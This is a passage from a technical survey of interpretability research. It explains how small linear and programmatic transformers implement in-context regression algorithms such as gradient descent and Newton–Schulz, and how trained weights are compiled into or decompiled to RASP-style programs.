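| Positional encoding | None, so the examples form an unordered set | Attention depends only on content |
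| Softmax | Plain dot products as attention weights (linear attention) | Each layer is a polynomial in its inputs |
| MLPs and normalisation | None | Attention does all the work |
| Separate query, key, value and output matrices | The QK and OV products | No arbitrary basis inside a head |
| Unembedding | One fixed coordinate of the query's vector, often with its sign flipped | No output table to interpret |

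Ren, Wang and Lee (2024) go further in *Learning and Transferring Sparse Contextual Bigrams with Linear Transformers*. Their model amounts to setting certain blocks of the weight matrices to zero by hand, which they describe as common practice in theoretical work. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) likewise reduces a whole attention layer to two blocks of weights, and *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) uses a similar reduced layer.

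These steps carry different risks. Merging the query and key matrices into the QK product loses nothing, but researchers can't discover an unexpected method in a block they have set to zero. The choice of training data can also make a result less surprising. In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning*, the training sequences contain the successive estimates of a known algorithm, so finding that algorithm in the weights would be unsurprising.

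### One layer, one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent finds $w$ by starting from a guess and repeatedly changing it in the direction that reduces the error. With the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)^2$ and step size $\eta$, one step from $w_0$ gives

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta\sum_i (w_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the new weight is $0.1 \times (2\times 1 + 3\times 2) = 0.8$. The prediction for the query 3 is therefore $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$.

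Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights with which one linear attention layer does the same calculation. Each example is a token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the query is $(x_q, -w_0x_q)$, which is $(3, 0)$ here. The layer updates every token $e_j$ by

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + \sum_i \left(e_j^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_i\right) W_OW_V\, e_i$$

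where the sum runs over the examples only. For one-dimensional inputs, the two products are

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_OW_V = \eta\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\w_0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

With this QK product, the attention score between two tokens is $x_jx_i$. The OV product turns each example into its current error times the step size, $\eta(w_0x_i - y_i)$, and puts it in the $y$ slot. Multiplying the two and adding over the examples changes the $y$ slot of token $j$ by

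$$\eta\sum_i (w_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i\,x_j = -(w_1 - w_0)\,x_j$$

In the worked example, the query is 3 and $w_0$ is 0:

| Example | Attention score | Value in the $y$ slot | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,2)$ | $3\times1 = 3$ | $-0.2$ | $-0.6$ |
| $(2,3)$ | $3\times2 = 6$ | $-0.3$ | $-1.8$ |

The query's $y$ slot goes from 0 to −2.4, and flipping the sign gives the prediction, 2.4. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples, so in their formula the step size would be 0.2.)

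The layer also updates the examples, changing their $y$ slots from 2 and 3 to 1.2 and 1.4, the errors that remain when $w$ is 0.8. A second copy of the layer uses those errors to bring the prediction to 3.6. A third brings it to 4.2, and further layers move it closer to 4.8, the least-squares answer. The network never has to store $w$, because each layer updates the data instead.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. After they corrected for one arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrix products closely matched the construction. Averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a network with the same loss as either. The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent on inputs larger than those in training, where both did badly. The matching weights are stronger evidence that the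 layer learned gradient descent than matching outputs alone would be. The match depended on varied training data and failed when the layer was trained on only 128 tasks.

Even so, the layer has more than one natural description. We can group the multiplications behind 2.4 in two ways:

$$\big[0.1\,(2\times1 + 3\times2)\big]\times 3 \;=\; 0.1\,\big[2\,(1\times3) + 3\,(2\times3)\big]$$

The left side learns a weight, 0.8, and applies it to the query. The right side adds up the known answers, each weighted by the product of its input and the query, which statisticians call kernel smoothing. Linear attention can run in either order, but only the left side's order produces the number 0.8. Von Oswald and colleagues accept that the two are equivalent for a single layer, but argue that kernel smoothing is too limited a description of deeper networks.

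### What the paired tokens take for granted

The construction assumes that each input is in the same token as its answer. An attention head multiplies a token's value by a score based on that token's key, so $x_i$ and $y_i$ must be in the same token for the head to multiply them. In ordinary text, a question and its answer are separate tokens. Written that way, the worked example would be the sequence 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, and without positional encodings the network couldn't match each answer to its input.

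In another construction by von Oswald and colleagues, an extra attention layer pairs each input with its answer by using positional encodings to copy the answer from the next token. They also trained two-layer networks on sequences in which inputs and answers alternated. These networks reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token. This suggests that the first layer did the pairing and the second took the gradient step.

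Training worked only when the first layer had a softmax. Pairing the tokens therefore removes the need for a whole layer, along with positional encodings and a softmax. The network may still perform the gradient step when those parts are restored, but that step is then only half of the algorithm.

### A construction that needs embeddings and positions

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, had already shown that a more standard transformer can carry out gradient descent. Their construction keeps the softmax, MLPs and layer normalisation, and places $x$ and $y$ in separate tokens. The embedding pads each input with zeros to leave space for intermediate results. The position vectors contain a query and a key for every layer that determine which token attends to which.

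For one example, the network goes through roughly these steps:

1. Copy $x_1$ into the token that contains $y_1$.
2. Compute the error $wx_1 - y_1$ and multiply it by $x_1$.
3. Use the result to compute a new weight and write it into the scratch space.
4. Copy the new weight to the query's token and multiply it by the query.

The MLPs do the multiplication. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, curves slightly near zero, so for small numbers

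$$\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{GeLU}(a) - \mathrm{GeLU}(b) \approx \sqrt{2/\pi}\;ab$$

To use more examples, the network repeats the steps with further layers, taking one example at a time. In the worked example, $(1,2)$ moves the weight from 0 to 0.2, and $(2,3)$ then moves it to 0.72. The prediction is 2.16, while the paired-token layer predicts 2.4, even though both constructions perform gradient descent. Unlike the paired-token layer, this network stores the weight in its own place in the vectors, and overwriting it would change the prediction. Position vectors also direct the whole procedure here, so they could not be removed as bookkeeping.

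Akyürek and colleagues proved that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. Their best trained network, with 16 layers, gave nearly the same predictions as exact least squares. Probes could recover the least-squares weight from its activations, most clearly around layer 12. But non-linear probes did better than linear ones, whereas the construction stores the weight explicitly in its activations. The trained network evidently doesn't lay out its activations as the construction does, even if it computes some of the same quantities.

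### Extracting an algorithm from trained weights

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, worked in the other direction, from trained weights to an algorithm. Their networks fill in the missing block $D$ of a matrix

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} A & C\\ B & D\end{pmatrix}$$

in which the rows of $B$ and $D$ are, apart from noise, combinations of the rows above them. Zeros take the place of $D$ in the input. Regression is a special case. The worked example becomes

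$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3\\ 2 & 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

with inputs in the top row, answers in the bottom row and the query in the last column. The best value for the missing entry is again 4.8. Each row is one token, so attention compares whole rows, and a mask lets the rows attend only to the complete rows at the top. In the experiments $A$ was 18 × 18 and $D$ was 2 × 2.

The extraction simplified the trained weights in stages:

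1. **Remove heads.** Going from eight heads per layer to one had little effect on the error.
2. **Simplify the numbers.** Lutz and colleagues set every entry smaller than 1.5 times the average size to zero. They then grouped the remaining entries into clusters and gave each cluster a single value. Two distinct values were enough for the QK product and three for the value-projection (OV) product.
3. **Look for a pattern.** Both products were nearly diagonal:

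$$\text{QK} \approx \begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1 I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{OV} \approx \begin{pmatrix}\alpha_2 I & 0\\ 0 & \alpha_3 I\end{pmatrix}$$

4. **Put the pattern into the attention formula.** The identity matrices drop out, which leaves a short update controlled by three numbers per layer.
5. **Find a rule for the numbers.** In size, $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ was close to $\eta/\|A\|^2$ and $\alpha_1\alpha_3$ to $\gamma/\|A\|^2$, with $\eta \approx 1$ and $\gamma \approx 1.9$ in every layer. Here $\|A\|$ is the largest singular value of $A$, the most by which it can stretch a vector.

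The result is a two-line update, which Lutz and colleagues call EAGLE. With $\rho = 1/\|A\|^2$, each layer computes

$$\begin{pmatrix}A\\B\end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix}A\\B\end{pmatrix}\left(I - \eta\rho A^\top A\right)$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}C\\D\end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix}C\\D\end{pmatrix} - \gamma\rho\begin{pmatrix}A\\B\end{pmatrix}A^\top C$$

where the right-hand sides use the values from the previous layer. With these signs, $D$ approaches minus the missing block, much as the $y$ slot held −2.4 in the gradient construction. The second line fills in the answer. The first makes the problem easier for later layers by shrinking the directions that $A$ stretches most, so that its singular values become more nearly equal.

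To check the result, Lutz and colleagues ran the algorithm alongside the trained networks and compared them after every layer. The mean squared difference per entry stayed below 0.0006 on average over ten training runs, which means a typical difference of about 0.02. The entries of the input matrices are usually a few tenths, so the agreement is close but not exact.

This average hides another difference between the algorithm and the network. EAGLE computes $\|A\|$ for each matrix. The network can't, because its three numbers per layer are fixed after training at values suited to the largest matrices in a typical training batch. The network can therefore fail on a much larger matrix where the algorithm would succeed. Lutz and colleagues suspect that such matrices caused the occasional spikes in their training loss.

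The same rule appeared in two other designs. When each head had access to only one part of the data, the heads ran the update separately and shared only their changes to $C$ and $D$. When queries and keys had only five dimensions, the network first compressed the data with what looked like a random projection. This last case was less exact, since two blocks that should have been equal up to sign and scale differed by 28%.

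The procedure was possible because $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ occupied known slots in the input from the start, so nobody had to fit a map from activations to these blocks. The architecture also limits what the extraction can find. A linear attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, and once both products are nearly diagonal, the form of the update follows. Training produced the diagonal pattern and the values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$.

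### Gradient descent or something else?

Von Oswald and colleagues had earlier found the same update for the case where $D$ is a single number. Their trained five-layer networks did better than five steps of gradient descent. They could explain this by adding to each step an operation that replaces every input $x$ with $(I - \gamma XX^\top)x$, where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. They called the combination GD++. Other researchers, including Vladymyrov and colleagues, describe it as preconditioned gradient descent, meaning gradient descent on a problem rescaled to make it easier.

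Lutz and colleagues reject this description for three reasons. Gradient descent searches for a parameter, here a matrix $W$ with $B \approx WA$, but nothing in the training indicated that such a parameter exists. They also say the older view separates preconditioning from the gradient step, while the network does both in every layer. Finally, they find the update closer to the Newton–Schulz method, a classical procedure for inverting matrices.

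The argument about parameters is weaker than it looks. It is true that the network never writes $W$ down. *Context Collapse* (2026), which does use the language of preconditioned gradient descent, likewise notes that a linear transformer updates the answers directly and not a set of parameters. But Lutz and colleagues themselves give an equivalent form of EAGLE with the line

$$W \leftarrow W - \gamma\rho\,(WA - B)A^\top$$

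This is a gradient step for fitting $B \approx WA$, using the current $A$ and $B$. Multiplying $W$ by the original $C$ gives the same answer as EAGLE at every layer.

Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, in their set-up, the query's $y$ slot after any layer of any linear transformer, trained or untrained, equals $-\langle w, x_q\rangle$ for some vector $w$ that depends only on the examples. We can therefore always describe such a network as maintaining a weight vector, and the presence of this hidden parameter is not evidence that training produced a search for one.

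In GD++ as von Oswald and colleagues wrote it, a single head changes the $x$ and $y$ slots at the same time in every layer, as EAGLE does, so the criticism about separate phases doesn't apply.

The comparison with Newton–Schulz has more substance. Suppose the singular values of $A$ are 1 and 0.1, so that their ratio, the condition number, is 10. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 removes only 1% of the error in the weak direction at each step, and after eight steps 92% is left. EAGLE with $\eta = \tfrac13$ and $\gamma = 1$ also starts slowly. But if we rescale $A$ after each step so that its largest singular value stays at 1, a smaller singular value $\sigma$ becomes

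$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\,(3 - \sigma^2)$$

which is the Newton–Schulz formula. The weak singular value goes from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and finally 0.998. After the same eight steps, less than 1% of the error is left.

Vladymyrov and colleagues had proved that GD++ converges this fast, but still called it a variant of preconditioned gradient descent. The number of layers it needs grows with the logarithm of the condition number, and once the error is small, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each layer. Such rates are typical of Newton's method. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) finds that trained transformers behave much more like an iterative Newton method than gradient descent. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) proves that two linear attention layers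 can perform one exact Newton step for inverting a matrix.

The match with Newton–Schulz is exact only for $\eta = \tfrac13$, measured against the norm of the matrix being processed. The trained networks had $\eta \approx 1$, measured against the largest norm in a training batch. The networks therefore follow Newton–Schulz more closely for some matrices than for others.

GD++ and EAGLE seem to be two descriptions of one algorithm. They specify the same operations on the same blocks in the same order, so they predict the same result for every swap of activations. But the name "gradient descent" may lead people to expect, wrongly, that a network needs far more layers when the condition number is high.

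When Lutz and colleagues trained a network to output $W$ itself, they had to add bias terms to its queries, and the trained weights then led to the $W$ update. This network's answers agree with the original's, but it stores $W$ in its activations and the original doesn't. An intervention could therefore tell the two apart, and by that standard they run different algorithms.

Sometimes the weights are readable but don't match any named algorithm. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on data whose noise level changed from one sequence to the next. The models worked well even with diagonal matrices, which leave four numbers per layer. Two of the numbers give GD++. A third multiplies every answer by a factor that depends on $\sum_i y_i^2$. When this third number is negative, it shrinks predictions more if the answers are large, which is sensible because noise makes them larger.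 The fourth lets the answers change the inputs, and its effect resembles gradient descent with momentum, in which each step also depends on earlier ones. The full rule did better than GD++ and several standard methods.

### Putting some of the missing parts back

Restoring the missing parts makes the weights harder to read. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, one attention head with a softmax could not match a single gradient step. For small scores $z$, $e^z$ is roughly $1 + z$, and the 1 adds an unwanted constant. Two heads did much better because one can cancel the other's constant, and the trained weights showed this cancellation. A researcher examining either head alone would not have found the gradient step. Layer normalisation also made the match worse.

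Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, kept linear attention but restored layer normalisation and trained the input and output weights. The task was to fit a straight line with an intercept to 50 examples and give the least-squares prediction at a query point $u$:

$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are averages, $V$ is the variance of the inputs, and $C$ is their covariance with the answers. The formula requires division, which linear attention can't do exactly, since it only multiplies and adds.

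Layer normalisation can perform the division. If $c$ is tiny, the vector $(V, c, -c, -V)$ has a standard deviation of almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, so normalising it turns $c$ into about $\sqrt2\,c/V$. Hagiwara used this to build a two-layer network that applies the formula directly. The first layer subtracts the averages, and the second computes $C$ and $V$ and divides. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), uses masked linear attention.

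To see whether training finds this method, Hagiwara trained ten networks and checked whether the normalisation in the second layer divided by $V$. The correlation between the normalisation and $V$ was above 0.9 in only two runs. It was 0.51 in the most accurate network and 0.10 in the third most accurate. All ten networks had small errors, so most of them must have computed the answer another way or done the division elsewhere.

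The inputs may have made a substitute for division easy to find. With 50 inputs from a standard normal distribution, $V$ is usually between 0.6 and 1.4, and a network could approximate $1/V$ over that narrow range by multiplying and adding. Inputs with a much wider or narrower spread would help to show which networks divide.

Even the run that Hagiwara studied in detail needed some decoding, because a trained matrix had turned each triple $(1, x, y)$ into four coordinates. One was mostly $y$, one mostly the constant, one mostly $x$, and one a mixture of $x$ and $y$. The arrangement can differ between runs because the attention weights can compensate for a change of basis.

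The answer no longer had a fixed position either. The output layer could draw on 204 numbers, four for each of 51 positions. One weight was far larger than the rest, and the number it multiplied had a correlation of −0.994 with the least-squares prediction. That number alone did not fully reproduce the network's output, so some of the other 203 also contributed, even though Hagiwara had added a penalty that pushes unneeded input and output weights towards zero. Although the network had only two layers and four-dimensional vectors, reading its trained weights clearly explained the main part of one run but left most of the other runs unexplained.

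## Transformers that can be translated into programs

Researchers can remove the embedding and the positional encoding for regression tasks, but networks that process text, brackets or strings of digits usually need both. Researchers can still determine what the internal vectors represent, either by designing the network so that every internal variable has a fixed meaning or by training an ordinary transformer and searching for a program that matches it.

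### A language shaped like a transformer

Both approaches build on RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021). RASP includes only operations that a transformer could carry out. Each program starts with two sequences: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions counted from 0. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Together, `select` and `aggregate` move information between positions, as an attention head does.

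This program reverses a list:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", the indices are 0, 1 and 2, and `length - indices - 1` gives 2, 1 and 0. In the first line, position 0 therefore selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0. These selections form a table of yes and no entries that acts as an attention pattern. In the second line, each position averages the tokens it has selected. Each has selected only one, so it copies that token, and the output is "yeh".

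The network also has to compute `length`. RASP does this in much the same way that a causal head can find its own position. It averages a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/3 for "hey", and then takes the reciprocal. Reversal therefore takes two layers, one to compute the length and one to move the tokens.

A RASP program specifies the steps of a computation but not the vectors that carry it out, which a compiler can choose. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, and ALTA is a later compiler that also supports loops. Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability tools because researchers already know which algorithm each network runs. The sorters and counters that Sun and Toneva compared also came from hand-written programs.

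Compiled weights probably don't look much like trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, whereas superposition is common in trained networks. Their attention patterns can differ too. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer that reached 99.9% accuracy with attention that closely followed a RASP program, but they had explicitly trained it to reproduce those patterns. In their other comparisons the similarity varied, and *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the patterns for reversal matched only partially. Compiled networks are therefore a fairly easy test for interpretability tools.

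### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained networks that convert directly into Python code. The residual stream of such a network consists of slots, one for each named variable. At first there is one slot for the token and one for the position. A slot has one entry per possible value, with a 1 for the actual value and 0 everywhere else. Each attention head and MLP writes its output to a new slot instead of adding to an existing one.

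An attention head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table matches each possible query value with exactly one key value, and the head copies from the nearest position that has this key. An MLP is a look-up table that takes two variables and returns a new one. The choices of variables and table entries are all-or-nothing, so gradient descent can't adjust them in small steps. Each choice therefore starts as a weighted mixture of the options, and lowering a "temperature" during training sharpens the mixture until one option is left.

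This design keeps position separate from content. It also rules out most changes of basis, because rotating a slot would break its format of a single 1 among zeros. The changes that remain only renumber a variable's values. For example, in one program for checking brackets, an MLP outputs 13 when a closing bracket directly follows an opening bracket of the wrong type, but the number is arbitrary.

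On a simple copying task, training produced the familiar two-head circuit. Friedman and colleagues also tried seven tasks from the RASP paper, on sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens, and reached over 99% accuracy on five. The solutions were often unlike programs a person would write. Their best program for reversal had three layers with eight heads each. A sorting program of about 300 lines relied partly on rules of thumb, such as having one head look for a 1 when filling the first two places and for a 4 when filling the next four.

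When the vocabulary is large, it is again unclear what the vectors stand for. To label names in news articles, Friedman and colleagues trained a network with a learned embedding that assigns each word to several numbered categories. The resulting program did better than a standard transformer (an F1 score of 76.1 against 70.5), and its code shows exactly where it uses each category. But readers still have to look at the words in a category to find out what it means. One category contained "at" and "In", but also "Saturday" and "match".

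Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, applied a stricter test to these networks, counting an answer as right only if every token was right. When ranking tokens by frequency, their best baseline program got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers. For adding one- or two-digit numbers, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%. Accuracy also fell when mixtures became single choices. At one point in training, an addition network got 90.5% of complete answers right, while the program extracted from it then got 14.2%.

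Reading the code did help explain some errors. One program, which reported how often each token occurs, made no mistakes on its test set but output 6 when given seven copies of the token 4. The attention head had correctly counted seven, but the output layer had no label for 7 because no training example had that answer. Someone who saw only the outputs might have concluded that the network miscounts. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens.

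They had less success with frequency ranking. Each of the two programs they studied had more than 2,000 lines, and although they could trace individual mistakes, they did not recover the ranking algorithm. Knowing the meaning of every variable is evidently not enough to recover an algorithm when there are too many variables.

### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses numbers in place of categories. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream at each position is a list of numbers. The list starts with the input, and each module appends one number.

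Each module has a reading step that decides which numbers it uses:

$$u = S(W_{\text{read}}, \tau)\,h$$

Here $h$ is the list so far, and each row of $W_{\text{read}}$ contains the scores for one of the module's inputs. The function $S$ turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose $h = (4, 7, 9)$ and the weights early in training are $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$. The module then reads $0.8 + 4.9 + 0.9 = 6.6$, which is not in the list. Zhang and colleagues gradually lower $\tau$ from 10 to 0.1, a process called annealing. As $\tau$ falls, the weights approach $(0, 1, 0)$, and the module reads 7. In their experiments, the networks usually learned the task slightly before they settled on discrete choices.

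Each attention head in this design only copies a number, unchanged, from a single position. It chooses the current position or an earlier one based on content and distance. Small MLPs do the arithmetic, usually taking two numbers and producing one. The answer is a weighted sum of the final list of numbers.

Zhang and colleagues extract a program in three steps:

1. **Routing.** They check whether a head almost always looks back by the same number of positions, or picks the largest or smallest value within a window.
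2. **Arithmetic.** They record each MLP's inputs and outputs, then use a search program called PySR to find a short formula that fits them.
3. **Assembly.** They drop variables with tiny weights in the final sum and substitute backwards from the output to the input.

One network had to report whether the last two bits, $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, differ. After merging two heads that both fetch the previous bit, its program is

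$$v = 3.57\,(x_{t-1} - 0.41)(x_t - 0.41) - 0.61$$
$$y = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x_t + 0.17\,x_{t-1}$$

Multiplying this out and rounding gives $y = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which equals 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they don't.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Discrete Transformer on 29 tasks, leaving out those whose rules PySR's standard operators can't express, such as recognising palindromes. On the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, 20 of the extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00. The lowest accuracies were 0.67 for dividing binary numbers by 3 and 0.02 for simulating motion in a magnetic field. An older method for recurrent networks succeeded on 21 of the 24, but it can't handle continuous quantities such as moving averages. The Discrete Transformer's programs had only small errors on all five tasks of that kind.

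Some of the programs work only under narrow conditions. The program for running totals adds the latest total to the number nine positions before it. This is correct for lists of ten numbers followed by their totals, because the next number to add is always nine positions back. With a list of twelve, that number would be eleven positions back, and the program would add the wrong one.

The program for running totals modulo 3 has a deeper problem, because its formula can't be how the MLP computes its values. If every input is 0, 1 or 2, the network only has to reduce sums from 0 to 4, and the formula is accurate for these. For a sum of 5, it gives about 1.3 instead of 2. One of its terms is $1.05/(x + y - 2.53)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two numbers being added, so the formula goes to infinity between the sums 2 and 3, which the output of an ordinary MLP can't do. PySR has found a curve through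 the points that the network uses.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style transformers with learned position vectors and translated them into D-RASP, a version of RASP with softmax attention. They did not change the architecture or the training.

A D-RASP program starts with a token variable and a position variable, each with one entry per possible value. The translation absorbs the embeddings into the program's matrices. Write $M$ for a head's QK product and $P$ for the table of position vectors. The attention score in the first layer is then the sum of four terms, with the matrices

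$$W_E^\top M W_E, \qquad W_E^\top M P, \qquad P^\top M W_E, \qquad P^\top M P$$

These are the four content and position terms from before, written as tables whose rows and columns correspond to tokens or positions. A change of basis doesn't affect these tables, but the split between content and position is still partly arbitrary.

In later layers, each route information can take through the network becomes a separate variable. Huang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact if every layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation, in effect dividing by a constant instead of by the spread of the vector. But the number of routes grows exponentially with depth, so a network with four layers of four heads becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

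The rest of the pipeline shortens the program. First, the researchers attach a trainable gate to each connection and penalise both open gates and departures from the original network's predictions. In the same step, they replace whatever the gates shut off with constants and make the normalisation linear. Next, they try to split each MLP into functions of one variable and replace these with functions from a library, such as one that picks the largest entry. Finally, they replace matrices with standard ones like "same token" or "previous position" where this works, and otherwise simplify the entries and leave the interpretation to a person. In the published programs, library versions replaced 34% of the selection steps and 19% of the MLP operations.

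The program for a network that finds the most frequent character in a string shrinks from 16 million lines to three. It averages the token variable over all positions to get each character's share of the string, then uses those shares as the scores and applies a softmax. The program for copying a string without repeated tokens is again the two-head copying circuit. For brackets nested up to four deep, the program spreads its attention evenly and compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, as in the uniform-attention models of Wen and colleagues. The networks for depths 2 and 12 weight the two kinds of bracket differently and need a slightly longer variant of this program.

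Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and compared the programs with them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. The table shows the results for the best network on each task. Each formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, and the network has to predict which symbols may come next.

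| Type of task | Handles longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

Programs can also show that networks with different circuits use the same steps. Ten networks trained from different random seeds to find the most frequent character gave seven different connection graphs after pruning, but only one program. A D-RASP program describes the algorithm but not which layer or head performs each step. Results were less uniform on other tasks. For one type of copying, the seven decompiled networks gave four different programs.

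### Does the form decide the answer?

Researchers who decide in advance that a transformer's algorithm will be a program may find only algorithms of that form. Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer are designed to learn only such algorithms. Their results show which algorithms training finds within these constraints, and an ordinary transformer might learn something else.

Zhang and colleagues showed that restricting a network's components can change the algorithm it learns, even when the task and data stay the same. Their network had to find the larger of the last two numbers, and it normally computed $x_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1})$. When they removed its MLPs, it instead learned to attend to the larger number and copy it.

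This objection applies less to decompilation. Any GPT-2-type network whose normalisation is close to linear can be fully translated into a program, so the program form alone rules out little. It is harder to find a short program that matches the network, and the method can fail to find one. If it produced a short program for every network, its successes would mean as little as those of the unrestricted alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

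Huang and colleagues regard the failures as a finding about transformers. Earlier work, including *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), had linked success on longer inputs to whether a short program for the task exists in a RASP-like language. On this view, networks that fail on longer inputs rely on tangled heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. The results mostly fit this view, but several details complicate it.

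Some of the failures have a simpler explanation. The network for binary addition got only 50% of answers right even at the lengths it had trained on, so there was no correct algorithm to extract. Huang and colleagues also took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate up to 50 tokens but failed on the longest inputs, and looked for programs that only had to match them up to 50 tokens. This worked for three of the six, so those three can be described fairly simply at the lengths they handle well, and the original attempts failed because the networks behaved erratically on longer inputs. For the other three, making the normalisation linear still destroyed almost all agreement with the original network.

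The method also missed networks that do generalise. All five failures among the formal languages occurred when the researchers made the normalisation linear. One of the five was bracket nesting up to depth 3, although the method worked for depths 2, 4 and 12. Depth 3 is unlikely to require a fundamentally different algorithm, so the fault probably lies with the method or with that particular network. The regression network that Hagiwara built uses layer normalisation to divide, so it would probably fail the same test even though its algorithm is short. But normalisation can't fully explain the failures, because most of the failed networks still needed a large share of their connections when Huang and colleagues left it intact.

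Results across random seeds further weaken the link between handling longer inputs and being decompilable. On one copying task, all ten networks handled longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. On a task with three interleaved strings, none of the ten handled longer inputs, but two could be decompiled. Successful decompilation is good evidence for the program, because the program has to match the network at up to three times the training length. Failure to decompile a network rules out only a short program of this kind.

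Even a successful D-RASP program can leave an important part of the algorithm unexplained, because an elementwise operation can be any function. Huang and colleagues did not try modular addition, but its circles would be hard to see in such a program. The embedding would be absorbed into the matrices, and the program would gather the two numbers, apply some function to them and read off the answer. Researchers would still have to work out how the network computes that function to tell whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

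## From simplified models to full-scale transformers

Almost every transformer whose algorithm researchers have fully worked out is small, and many lack parts that language models have. Findings from such networks can fail to carry over to full-scale models. If researchers remove parts before training, a network trained with those parts may learn a different algorithm. If they simplify a network after training by discarding detail in its activations, the simplified copy may behave differently from the original. A full-scale language model may also solve a toy model's task by different steps, because it learned the task incidentally while training on ordinary text.

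### Putting the parts back

The regression networks that learned gradient descent were trained only on regression problems, whereas language models are trained to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023, revised 2024), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues got closer to that setting by training networks to predict the next item of a sequence. In the basic task, each item is a vector of ten numbers, and the sequence follows $s_{t+1} = Ws_t$ plus noise. The matrix $W$ is different in every sequence, so the network has to infer it from earlier items.

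They hypothesised that the trained network fits its own estimate of $W$ using gradient-based steps as it reads the sequence. They call this mesa-optimisation, meaning an optimisation process that training produces inside a model.

For example, in the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is double the one before, and the network has two examples of this rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. One gradient step from zero with a step size of 0.1 gives an estimate of $0.1 \times (2\times1 + 4\times2) = 1$ for the multiplier. The network would then predict 4 as the next number instead of the correct 8.

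An attention head can take a gradient step only if each token contains both an item and the one before it. So the researchers began with ready-made tokens that contained both, and a model with linear attention and no MLPs or embedding layers. After training, a single layer's outputs almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with a fitted step size and starting matrix. Averaging the trained weights with weights constructed to perform that step barely changed the loss.

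Six layers were harder to explain. Stacking gradient steps works poorly here because of the causal mask. Each position can use only the examples before it, so early positions get worse corrections than late ones, and the errors carry over into later layers. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out a better method, which aims at the least-squares prediction

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \Big(\sum_{i<t} s_{i+1}s_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i<t} s_is_i^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}s_t$$

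where $1/\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. In the example, if we ignore that constant, the first sum is 10, the second is 5 and $s_t$ is 4, so the prediction is $10 \times \tfrac45 = 8$.

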